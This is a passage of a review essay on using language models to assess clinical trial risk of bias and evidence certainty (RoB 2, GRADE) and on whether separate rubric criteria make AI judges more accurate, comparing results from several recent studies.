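The official rule made some of Claude's errors harmless. According to one report, a psychologist had generated the randomization list with Excel's RAND function. Claude found this sentence but answered "no information" when asked whether the sequence was random. Under the rule, that answer leads to the same verdict as the correct answer, "yes".

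Other errors affected later answers. When Claude miscounted the patients who had been randomized or had finished the trial, it got the share of missing data wrong, and its answers to later questions about missing data were wrong too. In another case, it wrongly answered "no" to whether departures from the protocol had arisen because of the trial, so it left the next two questions blank, and no method of combining the answers can recover the missing ones.

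### A larger comparison

Huang, Tang and colleagues made the same comparison on 626 RoB 2 assessments of 201 trials, checking eight models' domain verdicts against published ratings. The figures below pool all five domains.

| Model | Own verdict correct | Computed verdict correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.9% | 70.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.2% | 69.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.2% | 66.2% |
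| GPT 5.1 | 55.4% | 55.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.1% | 51.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 46.4% | 66.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36.8% | 57.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 34.9% | 58.4% |

For every model, the computed verdicts were at least as accurate as the model's own, and the gains were largest for the models whose own verdicts were least accurate. Llama 4 Maverick's own verdicts were 15 points less accurate than Claude Sonnet 4.5's, but the verdicts computed from the two models' answers were about equally accurate, so Llama's main weakness was in combining the answers. Teams that can afford only a small model therefore have the most to gain from computing the verdict in code, which takes only a few lines.

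RoB 2 sets the overall verdict to that of the worst domain, and the ten models in the full study followed this rule in 94% to 100% of their overall verdicts. They were much less consistent in following the flowcharts that lead from answers to a domain verdict. The share of domain verdicts that followed from the model's own answers ranged from 51% for Qwen3 32B to 88% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The domain on deviations from the intended interventions, where most questions depend on earlier answers, was the hardest for most of the models, with shares between 23% and 72%.

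RoB 2 allows reviewers to override its algorithm, so a verdict that departs from the flowchart isn't necessarily wrong. But if the models were making good overrides, their own verdicts should have been more accurate than the computed ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro's own verdicts differed from the computed ones in 12.4% of cases, and the computed verdicts were 2.9 percentage points more accurate overall. Even if one of the two verdicts was right every time they differed, the model's own verdict was right in at most 38% of those cases. The same calculation gives a maximum of 38% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 24% for Llama 4 Maverick.

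These results need some caution, because another table in the paper conflicts with them. It counts the cases in which exactly one of the two verdicts was right, and for most of the models, the model's own verdict was right more often. However, the counts for all ten models are impossibly high given the paper's other figures. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, they add up to 805 cases, although its two verdicts differed in only about 343 of 2,769. The accuracy figures therefore seem more credible, but somebody should recompute them from the data. The paper's text also contradicts its table on whether the rule helped GPT 5.1 on randomization.

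Comparing against the reference ratings may also favour the computed verdicts, because the people who produced the ratings were using RoB 2 and had the same algorithm to guide them. A model whose answers go through that algorithm will tend to agree with the ratings partly for that reason, whether or not the algorithm is good.

### How a worst-domain rule treats errors

The worst-domain rule can multiply disagreements between human reviewers, and it can also make a fairly accurate model look inaccurate. Suppose a model judges each of the five domains correctly 85% of the time and its errors are independent. If a trial is low risk in every domain, the model will rate it "low" overall only if it gets all five domains right. The probability of that is 0.85⁵, or 44%, so the model will wrongly flag 56% of such trials.

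| Accuracy in each domain | Share of low-risk trials rated "low" overall |
|---|---|
| 85% | 44% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 95% | 77% |
| 97% | 86% |
| 99% | 95% |

The same errors do far less damage when a trial is seriously flawed. If one domain is truly at high risk, the model has to judge only that domain correctly for the overall verdict to be "high", so the verdict is right at least 85% of the time. When a trial is sound, each domain adds another chance of a false alarm.

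This makes a "low" verdict more informative than a flag. If half of the trials in a review were clean and the other half had a flaw in exactly one domain, a model with 85% accuracy in each domain would clear 44% of the clean trials and 8% of the flawed ones. Of the trials it cleared, 85% would be clean, but only 62% of the trials it flagged would have a flaw.

Real errors are seldom independent. A strict model would clear 85% of the clean trials if all its false alarms fell on the same few trials, but only 25% if no two fell on the same trial. A team can check a sample of trials by hand to find where its own model lies between these limits.

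*ROBOTO2* (Chintalapati, Lai and colleagues, 2025) reports errors accumulating in practice. In its web tool, a model answers each signalling question from passages that the program retrieves from the trial report. The program then applies the RoB 2 flowcharts, and a person can change any answer. On 276 trials in children, the tool without human corrections rated 101 as high risk of bias, while people using it rated 47 as high. The people replaced 42% of the model's answers. Seeing those answers first may have pulled their ratings towards the model's, so independent raters might have differed from it even more.

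The model was GPT-3.5, which is very old by current standards. But Chintalapati and colleagues also tested stronger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found that the strongest tended to answer "no information" too often. Since that answer often counts against a trial, a model that overuses it can give many trials a bad rating without reporting a flaw.

Letting the model choose the overall verdict wouldn't solve this problem, since models nearly always follow the worst-domain rule. A different rule might. Averaging the domain ratings, for example, would keep a single false alarm from determining the verdict, but it would do the same for a single fatal flaw.

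*Adaptive Rigor in AI System Evaluation using Temperature-Controlled Verdict Aggregation* (2026) proposes a rule with adjustable strictness. It concerns AI judges that break an answer into single statements and give a verdict on each. The usual method averages those verdicts. The proposed one uses a power mean, which for n scores is:

power mean = ((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more, and as p approaches minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score, which is what the worst-domain rule gives. Suppose a trial scores 1 in four domains and 0.2 in the fifth. The average is 0.84. With p at −1 the result is 0.56, with p at −5 it is 0.28, and under the worst-domain rule it is 0.2. The trial report doesn't determine which of these is right. The choice depends on how much worse it is to miss a flaw than to raise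 a false alarm, so a person has to make it.

A rule must also specify what to do when the judge is unsure. *Adaptive Rigor* describes a scheme that leaves "unsure" verdicts out of the calculation. If a judge answers only "yes" and "unsure", the score comes out too high, and if it answers only "unsure", there is no score. RoB 2 avoids this by defining the effect of a "no information" answer for each question, but this penalizes trials for poor reporting.

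### Rules for rating certainty

A program can easily do GRADE's subtraction, so developers of automated tools have concentrated on deciding which problems are serious enough to lower the rating by a level. They have tried to replace that judgment with probabilities, thresholds or explicit rules.

The oldest of these tools is SAQAT (the Semi-Automated Quality Assessment Tool), the checklist-based statistical model that Llewellyn and colleagues tested in 2015. It doesn't use a language model. Its Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities, first estimates how likely a serious limitation is in each GRADE domain, then combines these estimates into probabilities for the four levels of certainty.

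Small doubts add up in such a network. Suppose, to simplify, that each of the five domains has a 20% chance of a serious problem that would lower the certainty rating by one level. A reviewer who judges each domain separately will probably find no reason to lower the rating and leave it at "high". But if the problems are independent, the probability that no domain has one is only 0.8⁵, or 33%. The probability of exactly one is 41%, so the most likely rating is "moderate".

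The arithmetic is the same as in the 44% example, but here adding up the doubts may be an advantage. If the doubts are well founded, five are worse than one, and a reviewer who rounds each down to zero discards information. If they are mostly noise, adding them up makes the rating too severe. The network can't distinguish these cases, so its value depends on whether its probabilities are realistic.

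The tests of SAQAT do not settle whether the model or a fixed rule should combine the answers. Two people using SAQAT agreed closely with each other, but the network's ratings agreed poorly with those of an expert in GRADE, even after the researchers adjusted the network. Before the adjustment, the ratings differed for 12 of the 15 reviews, in three cases by more than one level. Some of the disagreements came from errors in the network, which departed from GRADE's manual on imprecision in two cases. In another case, the expert had lowered a rating because of what he knew about the treatment, which the checklist could not record.

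URSE, a rule-based program, uses measures that are easier to obtain. *Toward automating GRADE classification* (2025) compared its ratings with those of human evaluators on 115 Cochrane reviews and found 63.2% agreement, with a kappa of 0.44. URSE applies an adapted version of GRADE that uses the number of participants to assess imprecision and I², a measure of variation between studies, to assess inconsistency. It also includes the quality of the review's methods, judged with the AMSTAR checklist.

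URSE's accuracy was 97% for the number of participants, 98% for the quality of methods, 90% for I² and 73% for risk of bias. If a rating were right only when all four parts were right, and errors were independent, the expected agreement would be 0.97 × 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.73, or 62%, which is close to the actual 63.2%. The match may be partly luck, since errors can cancel out and human evaluators may consider things that the algorithm leaves out. But it suggests that much of the shortfall comes from risk of bias, the part that requires the most judgment. With perfect accuracy on that part, the same calculation gives 86%.

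High accuracy on the other parts may also overstate how well the tool appraises evidence. Counting participants is easier than judging whether a confidence interval includes benefits too small to matter. In the earlier example, that judgment lowered the painkiller evidence by one level for imprecision. A program can apply a simple substitute for a GRADE domain almost perfectly and still fail to assess what the domain is meant to cover.

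Learned classifiers show the opposite pattern, doing worse on inconsistency than on risk of bias. A 2026 scoping review, *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development*, describes EvidenceGRADEr, a system that learned to grade evidence from examples. Its F1 score, which combines the share of problems a system finds with the share of its flags that are correct, was 0.78 for risk of bias but only 0.31 for inconsistency. According to the review, the results for EvidenceGRADEr and URSE aren't directly comparable. Still, comparing I² with a threshold is plausibly easier than learning from examples what reviewers call inconsistent.

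Kamso, Whittle and colleagues (2026) report the highest agreement, in *A semi-automated approach facilitated the assessment of the certainty of evidence*. They wrote decision rules for three GRADE domains (study limitations, indirectness and inconsistency) and applied them to 374 treatment comparisons. Two raters then looked at the data and confirmed or changed each suggested rating. The final ratings matched the rule in every comparison with a single study and in 96% of those with more than one.

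This is weaker evidence than it looks. Only 82 of the 374 comparisons had more than one study, so inconsistency between studies was impossible in the rest. The raters also saw the suggested rating before giving their own, so some may simply have accepted it. People had already judged the indirectness of each study, and the rules also relied on risk-of-bias ratings. The study does support the narrower conclusion that once people have made the detailed judgments, a rule can combine them in a way that experts rarely want to change.

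The GRADE Working Group is building an official tool along these lines. In *AI-enabled GRADE*, Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues (2026) describe GRADErater, which has explicit decision rules for each domain and requires human oversight. The developers took the rules from official GRADE sources and had GRADE experts validate them, but Sousa-Pinto and colleagues report no figures on how often the tool's ratings match those of human graders. The developers are still evaluating the first version, which the group has not yet formally approved, and plan to add generative AI functions later.

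### Evidence grades that models state

A model could also skip the questions and the rule and state directly how strong the evidence is. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) found that grades stated this way are almost worthless, even though the models contain information about the right grade.

The study used 22 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, all of them open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and examine them. Each model processed short clinical claims, for example that a given service benefits a given population. Tayebi Arasteh recorded the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, and trained a simple linear classifier on them to predict which of four evidence grades each claim had. Separately, the models had to state the grade themselves.

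| Method | Median share of claims graded correctly |
|---|---|
| Classifier reading the activations | 47% |
| Model's stated grade, no examples | 22% |
| Model's stated grade, eight examples | 22% |
| Random guessing among four grades | 25% |

The stated grades had almost no correlation with the correct ones. Without examples, six of the 22 models failed to give usable grades, and the figures for stated grades exclude them.

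The study's checks suggest that it would be wrong to conclude that the models represent the strength of evidence internally but leave it out of their answers. A classifier that used only the words and letter sequences in each claim scored 78.9, while the one that used the models' activations had a median score of 71.8, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Adding the activations to the words brought no improvement. When the activation classifier was trained on two grading systems and tested on a third, its score fell to 52. It had apparently learned which kinds of wording go with which grades in these sources, not a general measure of evidence strength.

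The comparison with 25% is also less informative than it seems, because 48.5% of the test claims were graded "low". Always giving that grade would have been right slightly more often than the typical classifier. The classifier had learned how common each grade was from more than 14,000 labelled claims. The models saw at most eight examples, two for each grade, which would have suggested that all four grades were equally common.

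The grades are another difficulty. About 96% of the graded claims came from a database of trial reports, and their grades depended on how each trial ranked within that database on an automatically calculated risk-of-bias score. The models were given only the claim, not the trial report. A human expert would also struggle to guess from one sentence whether a trial ranked in the top or the middle of a database.

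The study therefore gives a good reason to distrust a grade that a model attaches to a bare claim. It is weak evidence about whether a model can combine answers it has already worked out, because the models in the study had none to combine. Tayebi Arasteh also notes that better prompts, or some training in how to report grades, might narrow the gap.

### Rules and discretion

One argument for a fixed rule is consistency. In the Lanzhou study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the same overall verdict on assignment trials in both runs less than 70% of the time. A fixed rule would have removed any variation that arose after the model answered the individual questions. Some of those answers also changed between runs, so some variation would have remained, but a reader could have traced it to particular questions.

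Being able to trace a verdict matters more as models assess more trials. If a fixed rule computes the verdict, a colleague who disputes it can find the answer responsible, check it against the trial report and recalculate. If the model supplies the verdict, its recorded answers may not explain it. About 42% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's verdicts on deviations from the intended interventions did not follow from its own answers, so someone could have confirmed every answer and still been left with a wrong verdict.

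The case for discretion is that nobody can write a rule for every study. Guyatt (2026), in *GRADE Meets AI*, argues that AI can't yet replace the judgment that GRADE requires. Guyatt, who helped develop GRADE and whose group is building an AI tool for it, lists what a person must specify, including the smallest benefit that matters to patients for each outcome, the source of the baseline risk, and how much of the evidence must come from high-risk studies before the rating drops.

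These are strong reasons to involve people, but most aren't reasons to let anyone combine the answers freely. A team can decide before seeing the ratings that a 5-point reduction in pain is the smallest worthwhile benefit, and a program can then apply that threshold to every trial. People still choose the threshold, but it can't drift from one trial to the next.

Much of the remaining discretion is in choosing the answers, which a fixed rule for combining them doesn't constrain. In the Lanzhou study, some Cochrane authors assumed that a trial had concealed its allocation because an experienced research network had run it. The reviewers, who worked only from the published text, were less willing to assume this. RoB 2 lets an assessor record the Cochrane authors' inference as "probably yes", and its algorithm then combines that answer with the others.

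A reviewer who dislikes a computed verdict can change "probably no" to "probably yes" until the algorithm gives the desired result, and the record will look as if the verdict came from the rule alone. Overriding the verdict openly, with a written reason, is more honest because a colleague can see that someone departed from the rule and judge whether the reason is good.

Unusual studies still need such overrides. For example, poor concealment does little harm when nobody involved favours either treatment. An expert may recognise this, but a program wouldn't. It is unclear whether a language model would, because the models that Huang, Tang and colleagues tested departed from the flowcharts without being asked to justify an override. A fairer test would show a model the computed verdict and ask whether anything about the trial justifies changing it. Reviewers who don't know the source of each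 proposed change would then decide whether to accept it.

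## Do separate criteria make AI judges more accurate than one overall score?

Separate criteria make AI judges more accurate when they cover what the verdict depends on. If they leave that out, a judge can be less accurate than it would be giving one overall score.

The designers of RoB 2 wrote its questions to fit the verdict. Most AI judges grade work such as essays, legal answers and research reports, which have no official list of questions, so a developer or another model has to write one. In their survey of rubrics, Chen and colleagues write that breaking instructions into checklist items "consistently" outperforms models that give a single reward score, but results from tests of AI judges have been less consistent.

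### More criteria or more information?

Suppose a developer prompts an AI judge to rate legal answers from 1 to 10, then replaces the prompt with a page of separate criteria and finds that the judge agrees with lawyers more often. The new prompt splits up the question, but it also contains information the old one lacked, such as that a good answer must cite the relevant statute. The developer can't tell which change helped without also testing a prompt that includes the same information but asks for one overall score.

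Adding detail to a prompt can by itself change an AI judge's scores. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Frohn and colleagues in which 11 models marked short answers in mathematics and English. The more information the prompt contained, the more reliable the marks were. Yoshida found the same tendency in three of four models that scored essays, but the differences were small and not statistically significant. The fourth model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, did no better with more informative prompts, perhaps because they were longer. A fair comparison of separate criteria with one overall score therefore has to give the judge roughly the same amount of detail in both cases.

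### True claims and missing ones

In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Zhang (2026) gave every judge the same inputs (a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer) and similarly detailed instructions. Each judge labeled the candidate answer as supported, partially supported or unsupported by the reference.

Zhang compared four ways of asking for that label. In claim-splitting, the judge breaks the candidate into claims and checks each one against the reference. In reference-splitting, it breaks the reference into claims and checks whether the candidate covers each one. In two-way splitting, it does both. With the holistic rubric, the judge considers correctness, completeness and unsupported detail together, without listing claims.

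The largest differences appeared on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions whose full answers cover more than one reading. Zhang prepared two candidate answers for each of 200 questions from the set. One copied the reference answer exactly and should get "supported". The other contained only the first half of the short answers listed in the data set and should get "partially supported".

One question is when construction started on the Sydney Harbour Bridge. According to the reference, it started on 28 July 1923, but work on the arch did not begin until 26 October 1928. The incomplete candidate gives only the 1923 date. With claim-splitting, Claude Opus 4.6 labelled this answer "supported", because the reference backs the one date it contains and checking an answer's claims can miss what it leaves out. With the holistic rubric, the same model identified the omission of the arch and labelled the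 answer "partially supported". It gave the same label with reference-splitting.

The table gives each judge's accuracy on ASQA, with the share of incomplete answers that it recognized in brackets.

| Judge | Claim-splitting | Holistic rubric | Reference-splitting | Two-way splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.8% (55.5%) | 85.0% (70.0%) | 97.5% (95.0%) | 90.0% (80.0%) |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.5% (16.0%) | 72.0% (46.5%) | 93.3% (87.0%) | 80.3% (61.0%) |
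| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 55.0% (12.5%) | 69.8% (45.5%) | 86.8% (74.5%) | 75.5% (52.0%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.5% (43.0%) | 81.0% (62.0%) | – | – |

With claim-splitting, GPT-4.1 and Gemini Flash Lite scored barely above the 50% that a judge would get by answering "supported" every time. The holistic rubric beat claim-splitting by 7 to 16 points, and reference-splitting beat the holistic rubric by 12 to 21 points. Reference-splitting used 28% to 29% more tokens (the units of text that a model processes) than the holistic rubric. Two-way splitting used 71% to 74% more and was less accurate than splitting the reference alone. Extra checks unrelated to the label can apparently weaken the effect of the useful ones.

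On QAMPARI, a set of questions whose answers are lists, the holistic rubric again beat claim-splitting by 2 to 7 points. Reference-splitting cost 63% to 69% more and could add almost no accuracy, because the holistic rubric was already more than 99% accurate.

Claim-splitting did better than the holistic rubric on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. It was ahead for all four judges, by 0.5 to 3.3 points, although the difference was statistically significant only for Gemini Flash Lite and Sonnet 4.6. The bad candidates in this dataset contradict the reference instead of leaving part of it out. For example, one question asks which side of the road you have to drive on. The candidate answer is "the right side", while the reference answer is that it depends on the country. Opus 4.6 called the candidate "unsupported" with claim-splitting but only "partially supported"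 with the holistic rubric.

The same technique therefore gained or lost accuracy depending on the kind of mistake it had to catch. The amount of detail in the prompts can't easily explain this, since the prompts were the same for every set of questions.

### What the controls rule out

One remaining difference between the prompts is that the holistic rubric mentions completeness and the main claim-splitting prompt doesn't. Neither explains that "partially supported" covers answers with something missing, so a judge that calls the 1923 answer "supported" may have interpreted the label differently.

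Zhang tested this with a revised claim-splitting prompt that included "factual accuracy and completeness" as a goal. On 50 ASQA answers, Opus 4.6 still scored 78% with this prompt, compared with 88% to 94% with three versions of the holistic rubric. This is good evidence that mentioning completeness is not enough. All the prompt's steps still concern the candidate's own claims, so the judge has no step for finding omissions.

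Allowing longer outputs didn't close the gap either. Claim-splitting scored 76% with Opus 4.6 whether the limit was 128, 256 or 512 tokens.

The form that the judge fills in may matter more than Zhang suggests. In another check, the judge received the holistic instructions but had to report its findings in the fields designed for claim-splitting. Accuracy was 80% for Opus 4.6 and 62% for GPT-4.1. On the same 50 answers, the models scored 88% and 72% using the holistic rubric with its own fields, and 78% and 58% using claim-splitting. Changing the form alone removed most of the holistic rubric's advantage. The drop was only four or five answers per model, so this needs a larger test, but a developer who copies good criteria into an unsuitable form could lose much of their benefit.

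All four designs ask for the verdict first and the lists of claims after it, so a model that didn't reason before answering chose its label before listing any claims. Reference-splitting still helped, which suggests that much of the benefit came from telling the judge what to look for. A judge that listed the claims first might do better still. It might also help to have a program mark an answer "partially supported" whenever the judge listed a missing claim, but Zhang scored only the label that the judge stated.

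### How complete does an answer have to be?

Zhang created the labels using a mechanical rule that favours reference-splitting. Under this rule, an ASQA answer is incomplete if it lacks half of the listed short answers, and reference-splitting checks for almost exactly that. Its high accuracy shows that it enforces a strict standard of completeness well, but doesn't show whether that standard is desirable.

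To test this, Zhang labelled 60 of the answers and disagreed with the constructed labels on nine. All nine were ASQA answers with the constructed label "partially supported". For example, one question was when the states ratified the US 13th Amendment. The candidate answer gives the correct date, 6 December 1865, but its constructed label is "partially supported" because the reference also covers the amendment's passage through Congress. Zhang labelled it "supported", which seems right, since the question was only about ratification.

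Those nine labels reversed the order of the methods. Against the constructed labels, Opus 4.6 got 59 of the 60 answers right with reference-splitting, 55 with the holistic rubric and 53 with claim-splitting. Against Zhang's labels, the figures were 50, 52 and 54. The other two judges showed the same reversal. Differences of one or two answers, labelled by one person who may have known the judges' verdicts, can't establish that claim-splitting is better. But the reversal does show that the best method depends on how strictly the user defines a complete answer.

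Zhang also tested answers written by Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, labelling each full answer "supported" and its first third "partially supported". The results are hard to interpret because a quarter of the shortened answers differed from the full ones only by an added full stop. For all three judges, the holistic rubric still agreed with the labels more often than claim-splitting did. Reference-splitting accepted only 19% to 36% of the full answers. A fluent answer seldom covers everything in a reference written by someone else, so a judge that treats the reference as a list of requirements will fail many answers that readers would accept.

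### Planted faults in research agents' work

An AI research agent searches the web over many steps and then writes a report with citations. It can make mistakes in the report or in the steps that led to it. To test whether judges notice such mistakes, *Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to plant one fault in a copy of each piece of work by strong agents. Two people checked every pair of original and altered copy. The final set had 472 pairs, with 140 faults in reasoning, 132 in tool use and 200 in reports.

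In the main test, a judge scored the original and the faulty copy separately on several criteria, and the researchers averaged the scores. The judge succeeded only if it gave the original the higher average. GPT-5.3-Codex had the highest success rates for faults in tool use (54.5%) and reports (47.5%), and the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B had the highest for faults in reasoning (45.7%).

Ties count as failures, which is mostly why these figures fall below the 50% that a judge would get by scoring at random and never tying. Qwen3-32B scored 0% on the reasoning faults, which would be almost impossible unless it usually gave both versions the same score. Some ties are reasonable. One planted fault changes "admits" to "admit" in a sentence about differential equations, and a sensible reader might give both reports the same mark. A swapped pair of citation numbers is more serious because it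 sends readers to the wrong source, but it is just as easy to overlook in a long report.

*Time to REFLECT* also directly compares overall scores with separate criteria. Four models scored either the whole text or only one part of it, and gave either one overall score or several scores for separate criteria. The table shows how often they preferred the original.

| Model | Faults in | Whole text, one score | Whole text, criteria | One part, one score | One part, criteria |
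|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | 3.6% | 0.7% | 25.7% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | Reasoning | 0.0% | 0.0% | 34.3% | 21.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | Reasoning | 22.9% | 37.1% | 56.4% | 55.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Reasoning | 25.0% | 24.1% | 55.7% | 55.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Reports | 10.5% | 14.5% | 25.4% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | Reports | 14.5% | 39.5% | 37.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | Reports | 32.0% | 38.0% | 34.8% | 55.3% |
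| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Reports | 12.5% | 32.5% | 23.2% | 56.9% |

Judging one part at a time was better in all 16 comparisons, by 3 to 34 points. This gives the judge less text to read but no additional criteria. It also gives the judge the part that contains the altered passage, an advantage it wouldn't have in real use. Someone checking a new report doesn't know where the fault is, so they would have to score every part, combine the scores and accept some false alarms. Some faults are also easier to see in the whole text. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were better at detecting that a report had drifted off topic when they read the whole report.

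Separate criteria had more mixed effects. For reports, they improved accuracy in all eight comparisons, by 4 to 34 points. For reasoning, they improved accuracy only for GPT-5.4 on the whole text. They made no difference in one comparison and lowered accuracy in the other six, though often by less than a point.

The reasoning comparison is fairly good at isolating the effect of separate scores from that of more detailed instructions, because both prompts list the same qualities. The judge either scores coherence, factual accuracy, specific information and synthesis separately or considers them together and gives one overall score. Separating the scores did little to improve the judges' accuracy.

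The reports may have been different because their criteria matched the planted faults. The researchers planted faults in relevance, faithfulness, expression and synthesis, and the criteria covered much the same qualities. The criteria for reasoning matched the planted faults less closely. For example, one fault was an agent repeating a search that had already failed, and no criterion covered repeated searches.

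Part of the gain may have come from a finer scale. A single score from 1 to 10 has ten possible values, while the average of four scores from 1 to 5 has 17, so exact ties are less likely. But judges of reasoning used the same finer scale and mostly didn't benefit, so the scale can't explain the whole gain.

### Criteria written by a model

Developers often have a language model write the criteria, because few can afford an expert for every question. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) show that such criteria can make a judge less accurate. They used JudgeBench, a set of difficult questions in which a judge has to choose the better of two answers. GPT-4o chose correctly 55.6% of the time without criteria. When it first wrote criteria from the question alone and then judged by them, its accuracy fell to 42.9%, below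 the 50% expected from guessing.

Shen and colleagues think that generic criteria distract the judge. Such criteria may also lower accuracy by producing ties. For each answer, their judge marks every criterion as met or not met and adds up the weights of those met. It then picks the answer with the higher total. Two competent answers may both meet every generic criterion, such as "explains its reasoning" and "stays on topic". Their totals are then equal, so the judge picks neither, even if one answer is wrong.

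To fix this, they keep splitting criteria until the criteria distinguish between answers. A model reads the question with eight sample answers and proposes a list. If more than two answers meet a criterion, the model replaces it with narrower ones. For example, "uses a suitable method" might become "applies the formula to the remaining amount" and "converts months to years". The program discards near-duplicates and criteria that favour answers from a much weaker model. The list grows from about seven items to about 20.

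| Source of the criteria | GPT-4o on JudgeBench | GPT-4o on human preferences |
|---|---|---|
| No criteria | 55.6% | 67.1% |
| Question only | 42.9% | 55.2% |
| Question and sample answers | 66.8% | 64.7% |
| Refined, equal weights | 70.0% | 71.2% |
| Refined, weights adjusted for overlap | 73.3% | 73.7% |

The right-hand column comes from about 10,000 choices that people made between chatbot answers. There, criteria helped only after refinement.

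The weights matter because overlapping criteria count the same evidence more than once. Shen and colleagues derive an upper limit on the judge's error rate that falls as the criteria become more informative and rises as their errors become more correlated. If all the criteria are equally informative and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, their formula implies that m criteria are worth only this many independent ones:

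m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If errors on different criteria have a correlation of 0.5, seven criteria are equivalent to 1.75 independent ones and 20 are equivalent to 1.90, so the extra 13 add almost nothing. With a correlation of 0.1, the same addition raises the equivalent number from 4.4 to 6.9. Splitting a question into more parts helps only if the judge can get one part wrong without getting the others wrong, which depends partly on whether one of its ratings influences the next.

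The gain on JudgeBench is also confounded, because half of the sample answers came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model than GPT-4o. When all of them came from GPT-4o, the refined criteria reached only 62.3%, so about 11 of the 18 points gained depended on Gemini's answers. JudgeBench questions cover mathematics, coding and knowledge, and criteria written by a model that has seen a good solution may reveal what the right answer contains. Refinement still added 6.5 points over unrefined criteria based on the same kind of samples. But Shen and colleagues didn't give a judge the refined list and ask for one overall choice, so their results can't show how much of the benefit came from marking the items separately.

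*Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) tested several ways of generating checklists for choosing between two answers and for scoring single answers, using one English data set for each. The checklists did not always improve the evaluations. Items that made them worse often resembled items people had written, so having a person write the list might not have avoided the problem. The results suggest that a reasonable-sounding item can still be useless, and that developers have to test items against known ratings to find out.

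### Criteria drawn from an expert's answer

An answer that an expert has already written is a safer source of criteria. *Beyond Pointwise Scores* (Yu, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) used 224 questions about US law for which attorneys had written model answers. The attorneys had marked which information an answer must contain and which was only helpful.

For a question about malpractice suits in Minnesota, the judge turns the required information into criteria, such as whether the answer explains that the plaintiff must serve an expert's affidavit with the summons. The share of criteria met is the answer's recall. The judge also breaks the answer into separate claims and checks them against the model answer, and the share supported is its precision. In effect, this is Zhang's two-way splitting with a separate score for each direction. Yu and colleagues combined the two scores with a formula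 that favours recall:

F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

If an answer meets three of four criteria and four of its six claims are supported by the model answer, recall is 0.75, precision is 0.67 and F2 is 0.73.

These scores correlated at 0.78 with legal experts' scores. A single rating from 0 to 4 by the same judge model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, correlated at only 0.35, even though the judge also had the model answer and a rubric. RAGChecker, a method that splits both the model answer and the answer being graded into claims but gives every claim equal weight, reached 0.38. Splitting alone therefore hardly helped, and the improvement seems to have come from knowing which information a lawyer would require.

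The comparison was not quite fair to the single rating, because the experts' scores were also F2 scores, calculated from their judgments of recall and precision. A judge that uses the same formula has an advantage over one that gives an overall rating, even if both assess the legal content equally well. A fairer test would compare both methods with the experts' overall ratings as well. Only one expert assessed each of the 100 answers in this part of the study, so it is unknown how closely two experts would have agreed.

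Writing the criteria took little of the experts' time. They reviewed all 979 that the model had extracted, changed about 12%, discarded fewer than 1% and added 2%.

### One checklist for every judge

*OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) collects more than 12,000 unsolved biomedical questions, which have no expert answers to draw on, to test how AI agents handle them. A strong model writes five to eight criteria for each question, and Jeong then freezes the list so that every judge uses the same one.

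One question is whether drugs that act on the brain's waste-clearance system could prevent or slow Alzheimer's disease. A good answer must mention a particular protein as a possible target, acknowledge that no such drug has entered a trial for Alzheimer's, and not claim that any has been proven to work. Each criterion has a weight from 1 to 3, and the judge scores it 1 if the answer meets it, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't. If the weights are 2, 3 and 3, an answer that fully meets the first and third criteria and partly meets the second scores (2 × 1 + 3 × 0.5 + 3 × 1) / 8, or 0.81.

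With the frozen checklist, the correlation between AI judges' rankings of the answers rose from 0.35 to 0.82. The earlier method already rated a few abstract qualities separately, so the comparison is between vague and specific criteria and is not a test of separate criteria against one overall score. It suggests that judges apply specific criteria much more consistently.

Jeong's results do not show that the judges became more accurate, because Jeong has not yet compared their scores with those of medical experts. The checklists may also contain mistaken requirements, which every judge would then apply. The model that wrote the criteria could consult a model-written answer, and about 74% of the citations in those answers were to papers that did not support the claim. Jeong never used these answers as a standard for grading, but they may have influenced what the checklists require.

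### Checking an item and noticing a fault

Even with a good list of criteria, the judge must be able to apply them. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 2,458 items. Each item asks whether a research report or a record of a coding agent's work meets one requirement. People labelled every item twice and settled the disagreements. The measure was balanced accuracy, which is the average of a judge's accuracy on requirements the work met and its accuracy on those the work failed. A judge that always answers "yes" therefore scores 50%.

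| | Research reports | Coding agents' work |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 94.5% | 90.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6% | 61.7% |

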